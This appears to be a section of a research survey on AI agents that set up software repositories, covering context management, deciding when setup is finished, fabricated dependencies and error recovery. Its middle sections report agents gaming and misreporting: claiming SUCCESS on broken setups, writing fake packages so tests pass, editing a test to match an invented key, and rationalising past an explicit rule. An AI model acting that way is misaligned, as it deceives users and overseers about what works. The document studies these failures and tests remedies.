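A simpler method is to replace old command outputs with a short placeholder and keep the model's reasoning and commands. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested both this method and summarising on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. One version of the harness hid outputs more than ten steps old. Another summarised 21 steps at a time and left the last ten unchanged. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

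| Model | Full history | Old outputs hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

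Hiding outputs and summarising both usually halved the cost, and summarising was rarely worth the extra complexity. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning solved significantly fewer tasks than it did with its full history, and it did worst with summaries. Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took 52 steps on average with summaries and 44 with hidden outputs, perhaps because a summary obscures signs that the agent is stuck.

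Combining the two methods worked slightly better than using either alone. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, the harness hid old outputs from the start and summarised only after many steps, which cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

The number of outputs to keep depends on the harness. In OpenHands, keeping only the last ten worked badly, but keeping 58 gave results similar to summarising. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that ten was too few because OpenHands leaves failed attempts in the history, where they take up much of a short window. A typical DeployBench run had fewer than 58 steps, so keeping the last 58 outputs would not have hidden any of them.

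Hiding text also changes an earlier part of the prompt, so the provider may have to reprocess everything after that point at full price. *CliffCompaction* (2026) warns about this problem with harnesses that continually drop the oldest outputs.

### Filtering logs before they enter the prompt

An agent can avoid much of the problem by sending a long log to a file and reading only the useful part:

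```
$ make > build.log 2>&1; echo "exit code: $?"
$ grep -n -m 5 -E 'error:|fatal' build.log
```

This prints the exit code and up to five lines that probably contain errors. The full log stays on disk, so the agent can read the lines around an error or try another search if `grep` finds nothing.

Researchers have also trained models to filter output. In *Squeez*, Kovács (2026) trained a small model to pick out the shortest passage an agent needs next from a log, file or search result. On Kovács's own test data, the model did much better than simple rules and larger models without this training. Filters can still remove useful text. In one example from *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026), the reference answer kept 12 of 20 lines, but the filter kept only six and dropped most of the explanatory text.

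The savings may be modest in ordinary coding. Kumar and Pandey estimated that shortening nearly every output above 200 tokens would reduce costs by 11% to 19%. Truncating the text saved as much as having a cheaper model summarise it. These figures cover only cost, so a better filter could still be worthwhile if it keeps the line the agent needs. The savings could also be larger during setup, when one untruncated log can be longer than the rest of the run.

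### Notes, search and separate agents

Short notes can replace a long history of failed attempts. In *RepoLaunch* (2026), an agent reads the commands from a finished setup, removes those that failed or were unnecessary, and tests the shorter list. Chen and colleagues record each past difficulty as a problem, a solution and a command. In one example, Rust's build tool failed because the library `libgcc_s.so.1` was missing, and `apk add libgcc` fixed it. BootstrapAgent's saved scripts and notes reduced token use in later setups of the same repositories.

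Searching large codebases and long documents is usually better than loading them in full. Belcak and colleagues stored long inputs as files and let agents read parts of them with ordinary shell commands. Accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +40 percentage points compared with putting the whole input in the prompt. The largest gains probably came from inputs that exceeded the model's context window. The amount of text agents read stayed roughly constant as the documents grew. This is encouraging for repository setup, where most source files are irrelevant, but an agent that searches for the wrong word can miss an instruction it would have seen in the full text.

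Another option is to divide the work between agents with separate contexts. In MEnvAgent, built by Guo and colleagues, one agent reads the repository and writes a short project summary. A second uses the summary to choose an image and write the setup script, and others run the script and check the result. If the setup fails, the second agent receives a diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues also separate scanning the repository from planning and running the setup, and SetupX has a separate agent for retrieving advice. These systems differ from single agents in other ways, so their success rates don't show how much the separate contexts help. The agents also pass information to each other as summaries, which carry the same risk of losing a fact.

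### Taking fewer steps

Reducing the number of steps may lower cost more than shortening each output. In Kumar and Pandey's data, the number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs, while average output size explained 4%. Some of this is true by definition, because every step adds to the cost. They also did not test whether agents could succeed in fewer steps.

Running many commands at once saves steps but gives the agent fewer chances to react to an error. On DeployBench, Grok-4.20 packed an average of about 11 operations into each shell command. It used only 0.75 million tokens per task but had one of the lowest success rates, though the low success rate may have other causes.

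Avoiding pointless waiting seems safer. GPT-5.3-Codex set a time limit for every shell command, and the tool stopped waiting early in only 10 of 1,898 cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro set one for 2% of its commands. An agent that waits once for a 20-minute build does not have to resend its whole history to check whether the build has finished, though Wang and colleagues do not claim that longer limits would raise success rates.

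## Stopping too early and faking missing dependencies

Even with enough time and a manageable prompt, an agent has to decide when the setup is finished. In the basic loop, the run ends when the model stops calling tools, so the decision depends on how the model interprets its own results. Many agents stop while something is still missing. When a dependency is impossible to obtain, many write a fake one and treat the passing tests as success.

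### How an agent decides that it is finished

In DeployBench, the agent had to install the software, run a "simple smoke test" and write a `RUNBOOK.MD` file with the status SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED. It then called the `finish` tool. The agent chose the test and judged the output itself, and nothing checked its verdict until the hidden verifier ran.

Wang and colleagues found that 102 of the 181 failed runs ended because the agent stopped. Of those 102, 60 had the status SUCCESS and 32 had the status PARTIAL. The table covers every run that an agent ended itself.

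| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Passed | Failed | Failed with status SUCCESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 28 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 32 | 4 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 45 | 3 | 42 | 17 |

Only 59 of these 161 runs passed, and one of the 59 had the status PARTIAL. So at most 58 reports of SUCCESS were correct, and 60 were wrong. PARTIAL was far more reliable, since 32 of the 33 runs with that status failed.

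The two weakest models often stopped with a setup they had identified as incomplete. The other three reported SUCCESS every time they stopped on a broken setup. Agents can also continue for too long, since 15 of the 94 runs that reached a time or step limit passed.

An agent can report a false SUCCESS without being dishonest. The agent ran a simple test, as the prompt instructed, and the test passed. The status was wrong only by the standard of the paper's experiment, which the agent was told not to run in full.

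### The AdaLoRA run

GPT-5.3-Codex made this mistake on the AdaLoRA task:

1. It read the paper and the repository, and created a Python environment.
2. It installed a GPU build of PyTorch and `loralib`, the repository's own package.
3. It wrote a test that built a toy model from one part of `loralib`, called `SVDLinear`. The test passed.
4. It wrote SUCCESS in the runbook and stopped.

The hidden verifier then ran `run_glue.py`, the repository's script for the paper's language experiments. The script failed with `ModuleNotFoundError: huggingface_hub` because the agent had never installed that package. The package comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes tools for them.

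The agent tested only what it had installed, so its check relied on the same misunderstanding as its setup and could not reveal what it had overlooked. Starting `run_glue.py` would probably have exposed the problem within seconds, because Python scripts usually import their packages first.

### Wrong targets and shallow checks

A check has the wrong target if it tests something other than what the user needs, like the toy model in the AdaLoRA run. It is too shallow if it tests the right software but barely uses it, for example by importing a package or printing a help message.

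Agents ended 102 of the failed runs themselves. In 86 of these, the agent had run what Wang and colleagues call a meaningful check, such as a script or training command from the repository, but the check tested the wrong target, was less strict than the verifier or missed a requirement of the task. In the other 16, all by GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok-4.20, the agent ran at most a shallow check. The distinction is unclear, because Wang and colleagues list toy examples as shallow checks but count AdaLoRA's toy model as a meaningful one.

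The distinction matters because the fixes differ. A longer or more demanding test can fix a shallow check, but training the toy model for an hour would still not have loaded `huggingface_hub`. To choose the right target, the agent has to find out which command the user will run. Wang and colleagues recommend using the paper and the repository to write a short version of the real experiment.

Both mistakes also occur in everyday programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and agents. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version of the code. Another agent tested a plugin with a mock client. After the test passed, the agent wrote that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung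 when the user tried it. In a separate random sample of 435 work reports, 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

Agents can also write a check that never runs the software. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build programming tasks from real code changes. Each agent had to write a test script that failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code. Some scripts only searched the source files for the text of the fix. These scripts met the requirement, but would also have passed in an environment where nothing worked. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was 85.0% including such scripts and 77.8% excluding them. The researchers had a model inspect each script during the run so the agent could replace a rejected one.

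### Why agents overrate their own work

Models are generally too optimistic about work they review. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate the probability that proposed code changes were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the changes worked. The reviewers could read the code but not run it, so an agent that can run a good test should judge more accurately.

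Asking the reviewer to look for bugs first helped somewhat. Across the models, the share of failing changes that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, a standard reviewer was 85% confident in a one-line addition. A reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would discard the new field, and gave the addition 25%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad changes, so it became more cautious without becoming better at telling them apart.

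Training may be partly responsible. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software that almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. The paper suggests that programming tasks give models clear feedback when code crashes and little when the result is useless, so models learn to treat code that runs as a finished job. This explanation would fit the AdaLoRA run, but the paper does not test it.

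### Repositories that nobody can set up

The clearest evidence on fake dependencies comes from *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report by Robin Matter (Uppsala University, November 2026). Matter created four small repositories, each with a dependency that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. One package was on a private server that required a login, and another was on a company's internal network. The third was available only from its vendor, for example after registration, and the fourth was on a server whose security certificate the agent's machine did not trust.

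Without the real package, the tests could pass only if the agent faked the dependency or changed the tests, so any passing run was fabricated, whatever the agent or the harness reported.

Matter tried Repo2Run with GPT-4o and SetupX with Qwen3.5-Plus, along with two other models. In the first runs, no rule prohibited the agents from replacing the package they needed. They first tried to install it normally. When that failed, nearly all of them wrote a stub, a module with the expected name and just enough code for the tests to run. Both harnesses reported success.

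Matter also altered four real projects. SetupX used public sources to correctly restore the parts removed from three of them. In the fourth, NoneBot2, a new test compared a signature with a value that depended on a secret key. SetupX searched for the key and tried to guess it. It then invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and edited the test to expect the matching signature.

Matter next added a two-sentence rule that prohibited the agent from writing, stubbing, mocking or reimplementing a missing dependency, and required it to report that setup was impossible. These runs used only SetupX with Qwen3.5-Plus, because a bug had spoiled the Repo2Run runs.

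| Place of the rule | Fabricated without the rule | Fabricated with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| SetupX's prompt | 16 of 16 | 15 of 24 |
| `CONTRIBUTING.md` | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 |

The rule in the prompt helped, but not reliably. Of the nine runs in which the agent didn't fabricate anything, only five ended with it refusing, and the other four reached the step limit.

The rule in `CONTRIBUTING.md` may have had no effect, because a difference of three runs could be due to chance. Many agents never opened the file. In a further test, the harness showed it to them at the first step, and 9 of 12 runs still fabricated. All 12 runs in the comparison group, which had the rule in the prompt, also fabricated, compared with 15 of 24 in the earlier test. That gap shows how much results can vary in samples this small.

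### Citing the rule and then breaking it

SetupX records a short written thought with each command, so the logs show what some agents wrote before they faked a dependency. One agent, missing the vendor's package, considered a stub at step 8, but recalled the rule and looked for the real package instead. At step 11 it recalled the rule again, then noted that, according to `CONTRIBUTING.md`, a separate job normally installs the package on the project's machines. It concluded from this that supplying the package was its own responsibility: "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." It then wrote the fake package without searching further for the real one.

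Another agent went through a similar sequence in a single reply. It quoted the rule and correctly concluded that it should report failure, but then reconsidered. It wrote that a replacement was not really stubbing because "it's providing the missing dependency that the project requires."

Both agents described the fake package as part of the setup, so the rule no longer seemed to apply, and neither openly rejected it. These thoughts may not be the real reason the agents acted as they did. But the rule was clear enough to follow, since another agent quoted the same sentences from `CONTRIBUTING.md` and refused.

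### Remedies in a minimal agent

SetupX and Repo2Run have many parts that could influence the result, so Matter built a simpler harness, MinimalSetupAgent. Its agent could run shell commands and finish with an explanation. Matter tested it eight times on each of two impossible repositories, which had been rewritten to look more realistic. The table shows how many of the 16 runs involved fabrication.

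| Change to the harness | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also bans stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that also bans stand-ins, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Explicit rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Explicit rule, reporting tool and automatic stop | 0 | 0 |

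The reporting tool let an agent send a description of a problem to a human reviewer. Adding the tool alone changed nothing, because neither model used it. Asking agents to report whether the tests passed, rather than to make them pass, didn't help either.

Explicitly banning stand-ins made the largest difference. The general policy prohibited hard-coded answers and altered tests, but mentioned substitutes only in the phrase "mock or fake data". Once Matter added an entry about missing dependencies, Luna faked dependencies in only 3 runs, and in none when it also had the reporting tool. Qwen needed both the entry and the tool.

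The automatic stop ended the run as soon as the agent filed a report. Matter added it because some agents reported the problem and then kept working. With only the explicit rule in the prompt, Qwen fabricated missing dependencies in 3 runs and used up all 60 steps in the other 13. When the tool and the stop were added, it reported the problem in 15 runs and reached the step limit in one. The drop from 3 fabrications to 0 could be chance, but the change from running out of steps to reporting the problem is hard to explain by chance. Matter did not test the explicit rule and the tool without the stop, so the stop's separate effect is unknown.

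The remedies caused no false alarms on a third repository, which had a working setup script. Both models set it up in all eight runs of every condition and never reported a problem. A harder repository would be a better test, because an agent that can report a problem instead of finishing might give up on a setup it could have completed.

### Mixed results in Repo2Run and SetupX

Matter then added the most successful combination to the two full harnesses, again with Qwen3.5-Plus and 16 runs per version.

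| Version | Repo2Run: fabricated | Repo2Run: reported | SetupX: fabricated | SetupX: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Remedy in the harness's usual format | 16 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Remedy with native tool calls | 13 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Native tool calls and MinimalSetupAgent's prompt | 0 | 16 | Not tested | Not tested |

Both harnesses normally read the agent's next action from its written reply. With native tool calls, the model instead picks each action from a list of tools through a dedicated interface. Switching to native tool calls was enough for SetupX but not for Repo2Run, whose prompt strongly emphasises passing the tests and whose harness repeats this goal after every step. The switch worked for Repo2Run only after Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminder. Matter made both changes together, so either one might have been enough.

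These results come from a student report with a few invented repositories, 16 runs per condition and only two models in the main tests. The early repositories may also have looked artificial. One agent said its repository seemed to be only a test setup, and an agent that thinks so may see little harm in a stub. The largest effects, from 16 fabrications to none, are very unlikely to be due to chance. The study doesn't show how often agents fake dependencies in ordinary projects, where most packages are available.

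### Comparison with tests of cheating

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applied the same logic to programming tasks by changing the tests to contradict the task description, so that any passing solution had to cheat. On simple tasks, a strict instruction to stop and explain the faulty test reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On tasks in real repositories, a similar instruction reduced it only from 66% to 54%. When the agent could also flag the task for a human and end the run, the rate fell to 9%. That option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

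Zhong and colleagues also recommend making test files read-only. This would have stopped SetupX from editing the signature test in NoneBot2, but a fake package can still make unmodified tests pass.

Matter took the reporting tool and the general policy from *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026). Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests and measured how often they hard-coded answers or edited the test files. The rate was 23.6% with neither the tool nor the policy, 15.0% with the tool alone, 9.7% with the policy alone and 5.3% with both. The number of problems solved did not detectably fall. Of the 154 reports the models filed, 153 correctly identified the fault.

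The tool alone helped in Gomez's study but not in Matter's. The policy's effect differed even more between the studies. It reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating from 15.6% to zero on Gomez's problems, but with the same policy Luna fabricated in all 16 of Matter's runs. One likely reason is that the policy names the kinds of cheating that Gomez measured and barely mentions missing dependencies. Gomez's problems also had correct solutions that an honest agent could find, whereas in Matter's repositories an honest agent could only report failure.

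Clearer error messages are unlikely to solve this. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents mostly invented results when nothing in their input showed that a tool had failed. Agents that received a clear failure signal reported it honestly. But in Matter's runs, the agents fabricated even though the installation visibly failed, perhaps because they had a test suite to satisfy.

### When a stand-in is legitimate

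Developers routinely replace dependencies on purpose. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) describes this practice, called mocking, as a core part of unit tests, which check one part of a program in isolation. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) gives an example from the advertising library Prebid.js, where a test replaces the function that generates IDs with one that always returns the same value. The real function still exists, and the replacement lasts only for the test, where any reader can see it.

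The fake packages in Matter's study were different because the tests were supposed to use the real packages, and the program itself needed them. Anyone who later ran the program in that environment would have unknowingly used invented code.

Some replacements provide the missing functionality, like the compatibility header GPT-5.3-Codex wrote for SILT on DeployBench. Matter's rule against reimplementing a dependency might have discouraged this repair. A rule for old projects should therefore allow compatibility code that preserves the original behaviour, if the agent tests and discloses it. It should still prohibit code that only imitates a package's interface.

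A plain stub can also be useful if the user agrees to it. Suppose the orders service in the earlier example also needs a private package, `orders-tax`, to calculate sales tax. A developer who only wants to change the order form may be happy with a stub that always returns zero, but it would be dangerous if the developer believed the tax calculations worked.

### Disclosure in the final report

Agents often don't mention gaps in their work unless something forces them to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and describe what their review had covered. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the gap.

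A fixed report form makes omissions easier to see. In ResearchEnvBench, Wang and colleagues required agents to list Python's location, the installed versions and which capabilities worked, and then checked each claim. Agents that left a capability blank made fewer false claims than those that optimistically marked it as working. A form should therefore let the agent answer "not checked".

For the orders service, an honest report might look like this:

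```
Status: PARTIAL
Missing: orders-tax 2.3 (private package server, login required)
Stand-in: stubs/orders_tax.py, always returns a tax of 0
Tests: 53 passed, including 12 that used the stand-in
Not checked: real tax calculations
To finish: log in, delete the stub, install orders-tax 2.3, rerun pytest
```

The status is PARTIAL even though every test passed. The developer can see from the separate count which results to distrust, and the last line explains how to replace the stub.

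A harness can detect some faked dependencies itself. If an agent installs a fake package from a local folder, `pip freeze` normally lists it with a `file://` address, which is suspicious for a package that should come from a server. A stub that the agent leaves where Python will find it doesn't appear in that list, so the harness would also have to compare the files the agent created with the names of the missing packages.

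## How setup agents recover from failed steps

In tests that Li and colleagues published in November 2026, 41% to 67% of successful setup runs needed at least one repair, depending on the benchmark.

How an agent responds to an error seems to affect whether it succeeds. On DeployBench, Wang and colleagues found that agents inspected a log or adapted the command after 52.9% of failed commands in successful runs and 36.3% in failed runs. In failed runs, they more often repeated the command or waited. Pan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their agent, Graph2Env, which spent 15.2% of its actions on inspection in successful runs and 9.0% in failed ones. Careful diagnosis probably helps, but these figures don't prove it, because an agent can fail on a difficult repository however it behaves.

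### Why repeating a command can make things worse

A command's result depends on what earlier commands left behind. Suppose an installation script upgrades the package `core` on its second line and fails on its third. If the agent reruns the script, the upgraded package is still there and may cause a different error. The agent installs something else to fix that error, and the environment soon contains several changes that the project never needed.

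The original mistake may also be a command that ran without an error. Li and colleagues describe an agent trying to set up DataHub, which combines Java services, Python tools and a web frontend. The agent's seventh command installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Node 17 comes with a version of OpenSSL that lacks an old hashing method the frontend needed, but the error appeared only at the fourteenth command. Undoing the fourteenth command would have left Node 17 in place, while starting again would have discarded the system packages that the first three commands had installed correctly.

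Setup agents handle failed steps differently. The table shows what each one stores, when it uses that information and what it then does.

| System | What it stores | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent | Past commands and their output | A command fails | The model chooses another command |
| Repo2Run | A snapshot before each command | A command fails | Restores the snapshot |
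| SetupX | A stack of snapshots and a collection of advice | An error appears, or the agent suspects an earlier step | Tries the advice or goes back one or more snapshots |
| HerAgent (November 2026) | A snapshot after each block of related commands | A block or its check fails | Repairs the block or returns to an earlier one |
| Graph2Env | A graph of requirements and a build script | An error reveals a missing or wrong requirement | Updates the graph and the script |
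| EnvPilot | Past problems and their solutions | Before setup starts | Adds relevant solutions to the prompt |
| MEnvAgent | Earlier working environments | A task uses a project it has set up before | Adapts the closest environment |
| EnvAgent | A plan, a Dockerfile and summaries of past attempts | An image fails to build or run | Revises the Dockerfile |

### Feedback loops

ExecutionAgent uses the simplest method, the basic agent loop, and doesn't undo anything. With GPT-4o-mini, it set up 33 of 50 projects within three attempts each. A single request to the model, with no feedback, worked for only 10% of the projects.

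Li and colleagues collected similar comparisons for two other agents. Repo2Run's success rate rose from 22.1% with a single request to 86.0% with its full method, and Installamatic's rose from 10.5% to 28.8%. The full methods add more than feedback, but the ability to see and correct errors probably accounts for much of the gain.

### Undoing one command or several

Repo2Run saves a snapshot of the container before each command and restores it if the command fails, so a failed installation leaves nothing behind. Rollback doesn't undo a command that succeeds but installs the wrong thing, like the one that installed Node 17. Li and colleagues report that rollback improved Repo2Run's results by only 3.1%.

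Zhou and colleagues designed SetupX to save a snapshot before it tries a piece of stored advice and to restore that snapshot automatically if the advice doesn't work. The agent can also go back several snapshots at once if it decides that a series of changes was a mistake. It may then have to restart a database, because snapshots don't preserve running programs.

An agent that can undo its changes still has to recognise which one caused the failure. If it undoes too many, it loses useful work, and if it undoes too few, the mistake remains.

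### Undoing a block of commands

The November 2026 version of HerAgent groups commands by purpose, such as installing system packages or preparing the test tools. It has little in common with the February version by Li and colleagues, which kept one setup script and corrected it after each failure. The new version works like this:

1. HerAgent runs a block of commands and a short check. If both succeed, it saves a snapshot and moves on.
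2. If either fails, it looks for a fix in the running container.
3. It adds a successful fix to the block's script, returns to the snapshot before the block and runs the corrected script from there.
4. If it can't repair the block, the model looks for an earlier block that may have caused the error. HerAgent goes back to the snapshot before that block, repairs it and reruns everything after it.
5. Once every block works, HerAgent runs them all in a new container.

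When HerAgent set up the database Apache Cassandra, its fifth block failed because the command `bin/nodetool help` did not work. HerAgent traced the problem to the third block, which had installed a Python driver from source code. It replaced the driver with a published release, added some missing packages and made sure the necessary build files were available. The later blocks then worked. Versions of HerAgent that handled one command at a time tended to keep working on the `nodetool` error itself.

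Li and colleagues tested several such versions, all running GPT-5.4, on 54 SetupBench repositories. A repository counted as a success if at least one of three attempts passed the benchmark's own check.

| Version of HerAgent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full version | 90.7% |
| Single commands, with repairs saved in the script | 77.8% |
| Blocks, but the model rewrites a failed block from scratch | 74.1% |
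| Single commands, with rollback | 53.7% |
| Eight arbitrary groups of commands | 48.1% |
| One script, which the model rewrites after a failure | 46.3% |
| Blocks, but without saving repairs in the script | 25.9% |

Not saving repairs caused the largest drop. The agent could fix its own container, but the fix was missing when the script ran in a new one. Among the versions that ran single commands, saving repairs also worked much better than rollback.

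HerAgent rolled back to an earlier block in only 20 cases across four benchmarks, and 14 of those ended in success. Rollback may help when an agent is stuck, but it explains few of HerAgent's successes. The full version set up seven more repositories than the version that used single commands with saved repairs, but it took an average of 21 minutes per repository, compared with 5.

HerAgent's advantage over older agents was small on two benchmarks. With the same models, it set up 87.1% of repositories compared with Repo2Run's 86.0%, and 35 projects compared with ExecutionAgent's 33. It had a larger lead over OpenHands on SetupBench, 70.4% to 46.3% with GPT-4.1, but HerAgent had three attempts at each repository. Its success rates in the three individual rounds were 48.1%, 63.0% and 64.8%. If the OpenHands score comes from single attempts, as seems likely, HerAgent's average lead on a single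 attempt is about half as large.

### Keeping a graph of requirements

Graph2Env keeps a graph of what a project needs, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct this from a long history. Each node is a requirement, such as a package, a system library or a service. An arrow from one requirement to another means the first depends on the second. Graph2Env marks a requirement as missing or satisfied when it has enough evidence.

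A program builds the first version of the dependency graph from the repository's files and tests doubtful requirements in a temporary container. It then turns the graph into a build script that installs each requirement after its dependencies. When a command fails, the agent looks up the relevant part of the graph, corrects it and updates the script.

In an example from Pan and colleagues, the Wegent project imports `docx`, which requires the package `python-docx`. Repo2Run overlooked that name in the manifest and installed the wrong package, while Graph2Env had recorded the correct one. In rq, the agent started a Redis server and then found that the build script did not install Redis. It added the missing requirement, and pytest found the same 690 tests in a new container.

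In September 2026, Pan and colleagues compared Graph2Env with Claude Code on 200 Python repositories, running both with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. Graph2Env made the tests loadable in 81.0% of the repositories, and Claude Code did so in 71.5%. On average, 59.3% of tests passed with Graph2Env and 50.3% with Claude Code.

Graph2Env's lead was largest on difficult repositories. It made the tests loadable in 69.8% of the 43 hardest, compared with 51.2% for Claude Code. On the 62 easiest, the rates were 93.5% and 87.1%. Difficult projects need more repairs, so a record of what the agent has done may be more useful there.

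Graph2Env repeats the whole installation in a new container before it finishes, which can take a long time for large packages. In 16 of its 38 failures, it ran out of time or steps before producing a Dockerfile. Its images averaged 3.3 gigabytes, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code, partly because it often installed compilers and rarely deleted downloaded files.

Pan and colleagues could not test Graph2Env without the graph, because every part of the system depends on it. The closest evidence of the graph's effect is that SWE-agent gained 12 points when they gave it the first version of the graph and build script.

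### Learning from earlier setups

Most setup agents treat each repository as a new problem, even though the same errors often recur. SetupX keeps a collection of advice from earlier setups. Each entry describes a problem, suggests a solution, gives commands and records how often the advice has helped. The collection that Zhou and colleagues tested had 600 entries, none from the test repositories.

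After an error, a separate agent summarises the situation and searches for similar entries. It ranks them with this formula:

score = similarity × (1 + success rate) × bonus

For entries with at least five recommendations, the bonus is 1.5 if the success rate is 20% or more and 0.6 if it is below 10%. For all other entries, it is 1. The Poetry advice from the FHEMPY example had helped in 37 of 63 cases, so SetupX multiplies its similarity by (1 + 0.59) × 1.5, or about 2.4. A new entry has a multiplier of 1, so the Poetry advice would rank above a new entry that matched the situation perfectly, even if its own similarity were only 0.43.

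SetupX's ranking could favour familiar advice over a better match. To reduce this risk, a model reads the ten highest-ranked entries and chooses up to three. This step raised SetupX's success rate from 86% to 92%.

The following invented example shows how SetupX could combine this advice with rollback on a project that uses Poetry.

1. `poetry install` fails with the message "version solving failed".
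2. SetupX finds an entry that suggests installing the conflicting package with pip. It saves a snapshot and tries the suggestion.
3. The error disappears, so SetupX keeps the change.
4. Three steps later, the tests fail to load because pip installed a version that another package can't use.
5. SetupX searches for advice again. It first reviews the previous suggestion and records it as a failure, then finds the Poetry entry.
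6. The agent realises that the package from pip would still cause trouble, so it returns to the snapshot from step 2.
7. SetupX saves a new snapshot and follows the Poetry advice. The agent compares the manifest with the lockfile, finds that the lockfile is out of date, and runs `poetry lock` and `poetry install --no-interaction`.
8. The installation works. A separate agent runs the tests, and SetupX finishes.

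Recovery in this example requires both rollback, which removes the damage from the first suggestion, and the search, which supplies a better one. The review in step 5 covers at most five steps after a recommendation, so if the tests had failed later than that, SetupX might have recorded the bad advice as a success.

In May 2026, SetupX with Qwen3.5-Plus passed on 82 of 100 repositories without stored advice and 92 with it. With Claude Opus 4.6 and the stored advice, it also passed on 92, at over ten times the cost. Only eight repositories were left to gain, so a better model had little room to improve the result. Opus might have done well without the advice, but Zhou and colleagues didn't report that test.

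Stored advice can also do harm. SetupX set up trax and neuralforecast without the advice but failed on both with it, though two cases could be due to chance. When Zhou and colleagues added 1,770 misleading or vague entries to the collection, the success rate fell to 88%. Without the model that chooses among the ten entries, it fell to 81%, no better than with no advice.

### Finding advice before an error occurs

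Before it starts setup, EnvPilot reads the repository's files, predicts likely problems and searches a collection of 667 past solutions for each one. Each search produces a ranked list, and a solution gets 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears in. This scoring favors solutions that appear in several lists. A solution ranked fifth in three lists gets about 0.046 points, while one ranked first in a single list gets about 0.016.

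When Chen and colleagues removed the stored solutions, EnvPilot's success rate with DeepSeek-V3-0324 fell from 75.0% to 62.5%. A language model judged success, and its judgments matched those of human experts in 98% of the 460 runs the experts checked.

The solutions did not help in C and C++, where EnvPilot succeeded on 15 of 25 tasks with them and 17 without. This may be chance, since it succeeded on 20 when Chen and colleagues gave it 15 solutions per task instead of 10. The solutions can also make an easy task harder. For one version of pytest, `pip install` was enough, but EnvPilot could waste time on elaborate preparations and fail.

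### Reusing a whole environment

Guo and colleagues built MEnvAgent to reuse whole environments when it works on several versions of the same project. It looks for an environment from the same version, or a slightly newer one if there is none. It then runs the tests and adds commands only if they fail. Using a newer environment assumes that it will usually support older code, which is often untrue, but the tests should catch most mistakes.

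If MEnvAgent can't adapt an old environment, it plans a new one. When the tests fail, one of its agents decides whether the environment or the test command caused the failure, and the system revises its plan.

Across 1,000 tasks in ten languages, 38.4% of MEnvAgent's environments had tests that failed before the bug fix and passed after it, averaged over Kimi-K2 and Gemini-3-Flash. SWE-Factory, another setup system, reached 29.8%. MEnvAgent took about 60 minutes per task, compared with 104 for SWE-Factory. Reusing environments works well for producing training tasks from many versions of one project, but it doesn't help with a project the system has never seen.

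### Separate verifiers

SetupX has two kinds of verifier. One is a separate agent that runs the tests during setup and tries to distinguish setup errors from bugs in the project. SetupX is supposed to finish only after this check succeeds. The other kind, the "prosecutor" and "judge" described earlier, examines the setup after SetupX has finished, so it can't correct that run. But SetupX can turn its findings into advice for later repositories.

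The verifier in EnvAgent, by Cheng and colleagues, is less independent. A program builds and runs the image, an agent summarises the log and suggests changes, and a fixed rule decides whether to stop. The process is mostly a feedback loop with the work divided between several agents.

With four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, EnvAgent produced an average of 43.5 working images for 54 repositories. Codex and Claude Code averaged 23.5 with the same models, but these general agents were told only to write a Dockerfile, not to build it or repair errors. Their runs averaged between 23 and 84 seconds, compared with between 12 and 43 minutes for EnvAgent. With Claude Opus 4, EnvAgent cost $10.50 per repository and Claude Code cost $0.58. The results show that building and repairing an image helps, but not that EnvAgent would outperform a general agent that did the same.

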